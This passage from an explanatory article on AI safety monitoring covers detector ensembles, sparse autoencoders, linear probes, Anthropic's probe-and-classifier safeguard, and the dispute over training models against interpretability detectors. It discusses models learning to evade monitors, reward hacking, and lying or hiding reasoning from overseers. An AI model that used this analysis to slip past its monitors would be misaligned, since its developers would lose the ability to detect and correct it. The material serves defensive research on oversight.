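λ Σ ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖²,

where Hᵢ contains adversary *i*'s vectors for a batch of tweets and the sum covers every pair of different adversaries. The term is small when the adversaries' internal vectors are close to perpendicular, so it encourages them to find the author's race in different ways. It is also small when the vectors themselves are small, and making λ too large prevented the adversaries from learning.

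The results are averages over ten seeds. The true-positive gap is the difference between the two dialects in the share of positive tweets that the network classified correctly. Leakage is how accurately a new linear classifier predicts race from the network's last hidden layer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Sentiment accuracy | True-positive gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% |
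| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% |
| Three adversaries, different seeds | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% |
| Three adversaries, trained to differ | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 68.5% | 25.1 points | 66.6% |

Three adversaries that differed only in their seeds did about as well as one. Han and colleagues found that such adversaries tended to learn similar representations, and using five or eight instead of three helped little. Training the adversaries to differ reduced the gap by about another third and made the results vary less between runs. This improvement over three ordinary adversaries is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this version also had an extra setting that the researchers could tune.

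Leakage hardly changed with any of the adversaries. A new linear classifier could still predict race with 84.5% accuracy after training against three diverse adversaries, compared with 85.6% after training against none. The adversaries made the network's decisions fairer but left the information in its hidden layer. The researchers attribute this partly to the network's lower layers, which stayed frozen and already contained the information. Iterative nullspace projection removed much more of the information, but it lowered accuracy and did less to reduce the gap in decisions. How adversaries affect behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a retrained probe can still read, and vice versa.

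### Ensembles of SAEs

SAEs seem well suited to ensembles because different seeds find different latents. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) compared two ways of combining eight SAEs. Bagging trains them separately from different initial weights and averages their reconstructions, which is equivalent to putting all their latents into one dictionary and dividing each activation by eight. Boosting trains them in sequence, with each SAE learning to reconstruct what the previous ones missed.

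For comparison, the researchers trained a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble. To measure stability, they found each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in four repeat runs, then averaged these values.

| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | One large SAE | 98.7% | 0.20 |
| | Bagging | 92.9% | 0.73 |
| | Boosting | 99.8% | 0.68 |
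| Gemma 2 2B | One large SAE | 94.8% | 0.27 |
| | Bagging | 97.4% | 0.63 |
| | Boosting | 99.5% | 0.58 |

Both kinds of ensemble were much more stable than a large SAE by this measure, but the comparison favours them. Each repeat run of an ensemble contains eight SAEs, so a latent could have a match in any of 32 independently trained dictionaries rather than four. If the chance of a close match in any one SAE is 10%, the chance of at least one match is 34% across four SAEs and 97% across 32. Bagging makes the collection of latents more reproducible, but it doesn't alter any latent, so an individual latent is no more likely to reappear in the next SAE.

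A larger collection of latents can still help an operator find a detector. Gadgil and colleagues chose the single latent that best separated examples with a concept from those without it, and trained a classifier on its activation. On four tasks with the small Pythia 70M model, the better of the two ensembles beat the large SAE by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Most of these gains were within the margins of error, and picking the better ensemble for each task exaggerates the gains.

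Duplicate latents make a concept harder to remove. Gadgil and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish professions using data in which, for example, the professors were men and the nurses were women. They then ablated the 20 latents most related to gender and measured how much of the accuracy lost on balanced data this recovered. For professors and nurses, the large SAE recovered 4.7%, boosting 6.6% and bagging 2.1%. They suggest that bagging produced more than 20 similar gender latents, so some remained after the ablation. A penalty on a few latents from a bagged ensemble could leave their duplicates unpenalised.

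Gerasimov and colleagues built a single SAE from several runs. They collected the latents from multiple SAEs and went through them in order, discarding any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one they had already kept. They then estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across the runs and used the 16,384 most frequent to initialise a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens.

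The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly higher on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 compared with 0.656) and on automatic explanations (0.850 compared with 0.818), but slightly lower on two tests of whether ablating latents removes the intended information. Even the brief training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable latents help with reconstruction.

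A monitor that uses only the most reproducible latents may miss a rare behaviour that corresponds to a discarded latent. Keeping every distinct latent avoids this, but finding an unstable one can take many runs. If a latent has a 5% chance of reappearing in each SAE, the chance of finding it again is 40% with ten SAEs and 92% with fifty.

Neither study trained a language model against the latents, so the results cover reconstruction, reproducibility and detection but not whether ensembles resist optimisation. A stress test of activation monitors found no clear benefit from larger ensembles of linear probes.

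### Shared mistakes between different methods

An operator can also combine detectors that work differently. The table lists what shapes their errors.

| Detector | What it reads | What shapes its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The monitored model's activations | Labelled examples, choice of layer |
| SAE latent | The monitored model's activations | SAE training text and seed, examples used to choose the latent |
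| Text classifier | The text | Labelled examples, its own pretraining |
| Language-model judge | The text | Its instructions and its own training |

A probe and a text classifier use different inputs, but they often learn from the same labels. If the person or model that labelled the examples marked every coded request for a weapon as harmless, both detectors will learn to ignore such requests. They can also share gaps in their training data. If all the examples are in English, neither detector has been trained to work in Welsh. A language-model judge needs no labelled examples, but it becomes a source of shared errors if it also labelled the probe's training examples, as Gemini did for the hallucination probes of Prasad and colleagues.

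The direct way to measure overlap is to run both detectors on the same harmful texts and count the ones that both miss. Let *a* and *b* be the shares that each detector misses. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is *ab*. In general it is

ab + φ√(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)),

where φ is the correlation between missing a text with one detector and missing it with the other. If each detector misses 10% of harmful texts, independence implies that both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second detector removes less than half of the first one's misses.

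Several details affect this measurement:

- **Harmful texts only.** Two good detectors will have highly correlated scores across a mixture of harmful and harmless texts simply because both can tell them apart. This doesn't show whether they fail on the same ones.
- **The thresholds for the combined system.** If either alarm blocks a response, the operator has to raise the thresholds to keep false positives at the intended rate, and then count the misses at these new thresholds.
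- **Difficulty.** Suppose that both detectors catch every text in an easy half of the test set and each independently misses 20% of a hard half. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss 2%, twice the share that overall independence would imply. Counting joint misses by category reveals where they occur.
- **Sample size.** If both detectors miss 1% of texts, a test with 100 harmful examples will contain one joint miss on average. Finding none in 300 independent examples only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

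A joint miss rate measured before training may not hold afterwards, because training can produce versions of the behaviour that several detectors miss, as it did with Wong and colleagues' language-model judges. Developers therefore need to measure the rate again on the trained model's responses, using labels that don't come from any of the detectors.

### Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier

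The most informative figures on combining methods in production come from Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe trained on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another built on a model about a third as large. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had asked to get past its safeguards. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

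The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The researchers also combined pairs of detectors by taking a weighted average of their logits. The best pair was the probe and the larger text classifier, which together clearly outperformed either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly and used more compute.

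To explain this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the attack attempts. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the larger text classifier's. Reading activations therefore seems to have added some diversity, even though the probe had learned from the same kind of data and from labels produced by another fine-tuned Claude classifier. But the correlation between rankings doesn't measure how often detectors miss the same attacks, because two detectors can disagree about which obvious attacks are worst and still miss the same subtle ones. The researchers also chose the weights on the test set, which probably made little difference because equal weights worked almost as well.

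In the production version, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier. The final score for these is

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

The researchers ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. It used about an eighth as much computation as an earlier two-stage system made of two text classifiers.

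The evidence that it's also more robust than that earlier system is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier system. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious vulnerability as a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could easily be luck.

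Like the cascade for Gemini, this design can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because those exchanges never reach the classifier. In ordinary monitoring, an operator can make such mistakes rare by setting the first threshold low. Training a model against the probe would be riskier, because lowering the probe's score could be enough to evade both detectors.

Running the classifier on every exchange wouldn't fully solve this as long as the system averages the logits. If the classifier gives a logit of 3 and the probe gives −4, the weighted average is −0.85, which points to a harmless exchange. Setting a floor of −2 on the probe's logit would raise the average to 0.25. Letting either detector raise the alarm on its own would preserve the classifier's warning no matter how low the probe's score was, but it would require stricter thresholds and a classifier call for every exchange.

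## Which detectors should be kept out of training?

A developer who trains a model against every available detector has none left to check the result. Some safety researchers would keep all measurements of a model's internals out of training. Others would train against a few and reserve the rest, which works only if the reserved detectors don't fail together with the ones used in training.

### The dispute over training on internals

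Opponents call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique", a name the writer Zvi Mowshowitz used in 2025. Penalizing the bad thoughts a detector finds encourages fewer bad thoughts, but also ones that are harder to detect. If training mostly makes them harder to detect, the developer loses the tool that would have revealed this. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts this argument for language models. Byrnes would make an exception if researchers understood a model so well that no problematic thought could escape detection, but he thinks that is unlikely.

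Byrnes also describes a design that might avoid the problem. In his simplified picture of the human brain, beliefs and desires sit in different places and learn from different signals. A detector could read the beliefs and feed into a reward that updates only the desires, so no gradient would push the beliefs to become harder to read. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way. He later added that even this design can fail, because the reward will reinforce any deceptive plan that arises by chance and that the detector misses.

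Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on other measures, since good behaviour in training is only a stand-in for good behaviour when the stakes are high. But he wants developers to keep at least one measure they never train on, and to avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. He would prefer this to be the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

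*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) defends research on the subject without claiming that companies should use the results in their most advanced models. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that some goals are easier to specify from the inside, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He distinguishes four forms of training on internals:

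- differentiating through a detector's score
- adding the score to a reward
- steering or ablating activations during training
- doing any of these while regularly retraining the detector.

Nanda expects such methods to work best when the model has a good alternative to defeating the detector, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. If an honest solution exists, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn, but it has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on the task.

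Bronson Schoen replied in the comments on Nanda's post that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations, for signs of trouble. If they train on the activations and can no longer detect the bad behaviour, they have nothing further to check. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. A detector that seemed to cure reward hacking would then go into use without any trustworthy held-out check.

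Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) may still work. He also doubts that developers have much to lose yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and thinks misuse probes are the only important application of internals that anyone has demonstrated.

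Schoen's objection is decisive unless some ways of reading the activations still work when others fail, in which case Nanda's answer is good. In the experiments described earlier, a retrained toxicity probe worked well after training against the original one, which gives Nanda some support. But three language-model judges kept out of training lost accuracy along with the judge used in it, which gives Schoen some support. They therefore disagree largely about which detectors fail together, which developers can measure.

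### Frozen and refreshed probes

Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining, for example every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. A new probe may still work on a model that was trained against a frozen probe. Repeatedly retraining the probe pushes the model to make the concept harder for probes in general to detect, although Nanda concedes that it would probably also make the penalty more effective.

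A commenter on Nanda's post questioned this. If a model has moved a concept to a new direction where a refreshed probe can still find it, the model may well move the concept again, but the commenter asked why the next move should make it unreadable when the last one didn't.

Flattening one probe can leave the concept readable, but flattening several can leave little for a further probe to find. In the earlier example, flattening one probe reduced the distance between the class means from 4 to 2.4. Suppose the developer then flattens three more, one after another, each with a cosine of 0.8 to the best direction remaining. The distance falls to 1.44, 0.86 and 0.52, and the AUC that a further probe can reach falls from 0.955 to 0.85, 0.73 and 0.64.

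Real training may remove information less thoroughly. The accuracy of the adversary that Elazar and Goldberg updated throughout training fell to chance, but a new classifier could still recover some of the information. A developer who updates the probe during training should therefore expect it to become a poor guide to what other classifiers can recover, and should keep a check that doesn't depend on linear readability out of training.

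### Why another seed is a weak check

Two detectors may miss the same cases from the start, or they may miss different cases at first and then both get worse when a model trains against one of them. Counting the cases both miss before training reveals only the first problem.

A probe trained the same way with a different seed is vulnerable to both. The logistic-regression probes in *MIRAGE* were so similar across seeds that the shortest shift that lowers one probe's score would lower another's by almost as much. Among the toxicity probes trained on different examples, the shortest shift that lowers one probe's score would lower a held-out probe's by only about a quarter as much.

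Bayes' rule shows how little the silence of a near-copy is worth. Suppose that, before any check, a penalty is equally likely to have stopped the behaviour or caused evasion. A held-out detector stays silent in 95% of cases in which the behaviour has stopped. If it also stays silent in 90% of cases of evasion, because it usually falls together with the training detector, its silence raises the chance of success from 50% only to

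0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

If it stays silent in only 10% of cases of evasion, its silence raises the chance to 90%.

An alarm from the near-copy would be much more informative than silence. The near-copy fires in 10% of evasions and 5% of successes, so an alarm makes evasion twice as likely as success. Running a second seed takes little compute and occasionally catches a model that has exploited one probe's quirks, but a developer shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as confirmation that training succeeded.

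Choosing a held-out detector is harder with SAEs because a latent found with one seed may have no close match in a run with another. Penalising one latent during training is less likely to lower the activation of a second latent if the two have a low cosine similarity. However, low activation of the second latent after training is informative only if that latent detected the behaviour beforehand, so developers have to test this first.

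To measure whether training against one detector also weakens the others, a developer can train a disposable copy of the model against that detector, on a task that still rewards the unwanted behaviour and where the behaviour is easy to verify. Any reserved detector that stops catching the behaviour in the copy would be a poor check on the real model. One that keeps catching it has passed a useful test, although another task or a longer run could give a different result.

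### Ranking the reserved checks

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) favours training on some measures and reserving others whose failures are as unrelated as possible. The table applies this idea to a model trained against a linear probe, listing the checks from least independent at the top to most independent at the bottom.

| Reserved check | What it shares with the training probe | What it can reveal |
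|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, new seed | Data, layer, method, use of activations | Exploitation of one probe's random errors |
| New seed and labelled examples | Layer, method, use of activations, often the labeller | Exploitation of accidental patterns in the original examples |
| New examples and a distant layer | Method, use of activations | A signal that has disappeared only at the original layer |
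| New examples, layer and method | Use of activations | A signal that linear probes can't read |
| Text classifier or judge with separate labels | Possibly some blind spots from similar training data | Misbehaviour visible in the text |
| Direct test of the behaviour | Possibly the choice of test situations | Whether the behaviour occurs in those situations |

The order is a judgement, and some steps add more independence than others. Using a neighbouring layer adds little, because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a shift at one layer carries over to the next. Changing the method also helps less if both detectors learned from the same mistaken labels.

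The ranking can also depend on how the probe was used in training. If training backpropagated a penalty through the probe, a detector that reads the text should be largely unaffected. If the probe's score was used as a reward, the model may learn explanations that mislead both probes and text-based judges, so a text classifier is less independent than its place in the table suggests.

A commenter on Nanda's post also predicted that training on a reward would defeat more probes than differentiating through a probe, which may break only the probe in use. Nanda replied that reward models with a linear final layer are already much like probes, and that developers have used them without obvious harm to interpretability. His example counts against the most alarming predictions. However, Ying and colleagues got weaker results in chat models, which suggests that training with a reward model may make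 probes less effective, though other parts of chat training could be responsible.

A detector can also stop being independent of training when developers train on a related behaviour. Nanda guesses that training on internals to improve coding style would do little harm to safety checks, but that penalising reward hacking might damage the detection of deception in general. The probe that Wong and colleagues used against reward hacking had learned from examples that included deception. A company that penalised hacks with such a probe would no longer have a deception detector untouched by training, even if it never intended to train against deception.

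### Reading the results after training

Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty based on one detector, keeps several other detectors out of training, and has some way to measure the behaviour itself. A detector "falls" if it catches fewer known positives than in a comparison run without the penalty, with thresholds set to give both runs the same false-positive rate. The comparison run and adjusted thresholds keep other effects of fine-tuning from being mistaken for evasion.

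| Result after training | Likely meaning | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The training detector falls and held-out ones do not | The model has learned to avoid one detector | How often the behaviour still occurs |
| All the old detectors fall, but a retrained probe succeeds | The concept is still readable, in a form the old detectors miss | Whether the model still acts on the concept |
| All the detectors fall, including a retrained probe, and the behaviour persists | Evasion has spread to every detector tested | Whether any other reading of the activations would work |
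| All the detectors fall, including a retrained probe, and the behaviour stops | The penalty worked in the situations tested | Whether the behaviour would return elsewhere |

When every detector's score falls, training may have removed the behaviour, or the model may have learned to evade all the detectors. Developers can tell which only by measuring the behaviour itself, however many detectors agree. This matters most for deception about a model's intentions. A program can check whether a model has replaced the function that runs its tests, but there is no equally simple check for whether a model believes its own explanation.

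A retrained probe can succeed even if the model is honest. An honest model still has to recognise lies to answer questions about a fraud or a spy novel, so a new probe should be able to tell stories about lying from other stories. Failure would be more surprising, because the model would either have lost a useful concept or represent it in a form that linear probes can't read. To provide evidence about the model's own honesty, the examples have to separate the model's own lies from its descriptions of other people's lies.

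Confirmed examples of spontaneous lies are scarce. A false statement may be an honest mistake, so calling it a lie requires evidence that the model represented it as false. If training has reduced lying, there will also be fewer lies to learn from. Developers can get many labelled examples by instructing the model to lie, but a probe trained on instructed lies may miss spontaneous ones, just as the probes that Ying and colleagues trained on other falsehoods missed sycophantic lies.

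Mistaken labels make the results harder to read. Suppose that the test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and that a share *e* of each has the wrong label at random. Then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(true AUC − 0.5).

With 20% of the labels wrong, a perfect probe appears to have an AUC of 0.80. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the labeller believes the model's most persuasive lies, a retrained probe will learn to classify them as honest and will score well on the test for doing so. A model that gets better at fooling the labeller could therefore appear to have become more honest.

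### How a held-out score becomes a training signal

Acting on a held-out detector puts some pressure on it, even if it is never added to a loss or reward, but that pressure can be much weaker than the pressure from training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a calculation by Matt MacDermott in which only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and models can easily learn to pass it without becoming aligned, a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

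Throwing away failed models and trying again doesn't by itself make the test less reliable. If the developer picks each new idea without regard to earlier results, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned no matter how many others failed first. On average, the developer would need between five and six attempts to get a pass.

In practice, developers build on whatever worked best. Suppose they make ten variants of a model, keep the one with the lowest score on the held-out detector, and make ten more from it. In each round, the variants' scores differ because of both real differences in behaviour and the detector's errors. If each source has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the ten scores is about 2.2 below the average, but behaviour accounts for only 1.1 of this. Five rounds lower the score by about 11, and half of that comes from the model increasingly escaping the detector.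 Once behaviour hardly varies between variants, nearly all further improvement in the score comes from the detector's errors.

Using a detector to make a few choices conveys far less information about the detector than training on its scores does. Choosing one of 64 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, while a reinforcement-learning run that scores 64 responses at each of 1,000 steps uses 64,000 scores. Choosing a checkpoint once is therefore a modest risk, but using the same detector to guide hundreds of decisions about data, settings and checkpoints begins to resemble training.

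Machine-learning researchers handle the same problem by splitting their data into training, validation and test sets, and developers could divide detectors similarly. Some would supply penalties, others would guide the choice of checkpoints, and a few of the best would stay unused until the final decision about deployment. The reserved detectors should differ in method and type of evidence, not just in seed. If one of them fires, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and look for the cause. But if the developer chooses a fix because it stops the detector from firing, that detector loses some of its independence, so the next version needs a check that played no part in the fix. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that the choice of what to leave out of training also affects the cost of retraining.

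### What companies have disclosed

System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, have begun to include evidence from the models' internals. In early 2026, Nanda described Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards as very recent and experimental, and did not think the company's safety case depended on it. Companies have more experience keeping the chain of thought out of training, which has proved difficult. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly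 near the end of training.

Redwood, a non-profit AI safety organisation, adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the chain of thought, so these errors may not be typical of Anthropic's work on the measures it does rely on. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. Schoen was more critical of OpenAI in his exchange with Nanda. He said the company had not shown that deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes models on reasoning about written safety rules, avoids teaching them to hide their reasoning.

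These incidents concern written reasoning, but a reserved probe could leak into training too, particularly if many teams build training tasks separately. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. Such a sample has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode if the error affects 8% of episodes, but only a 1% chance if it affects 0.01%. Redwood also suggests altering the chain of thought, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the reward changes. A developer could run the same test for a probe by replacing its scores with random numbers.

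Neither test would catch indirect effects. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that the accidental exposures are not the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He guesses that the models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers changes the reasoning too. Training on behaviour can likewise change the activations that a reserved probe reads, so developers need to retest the probe afterwards even if its scores never entered the training code.
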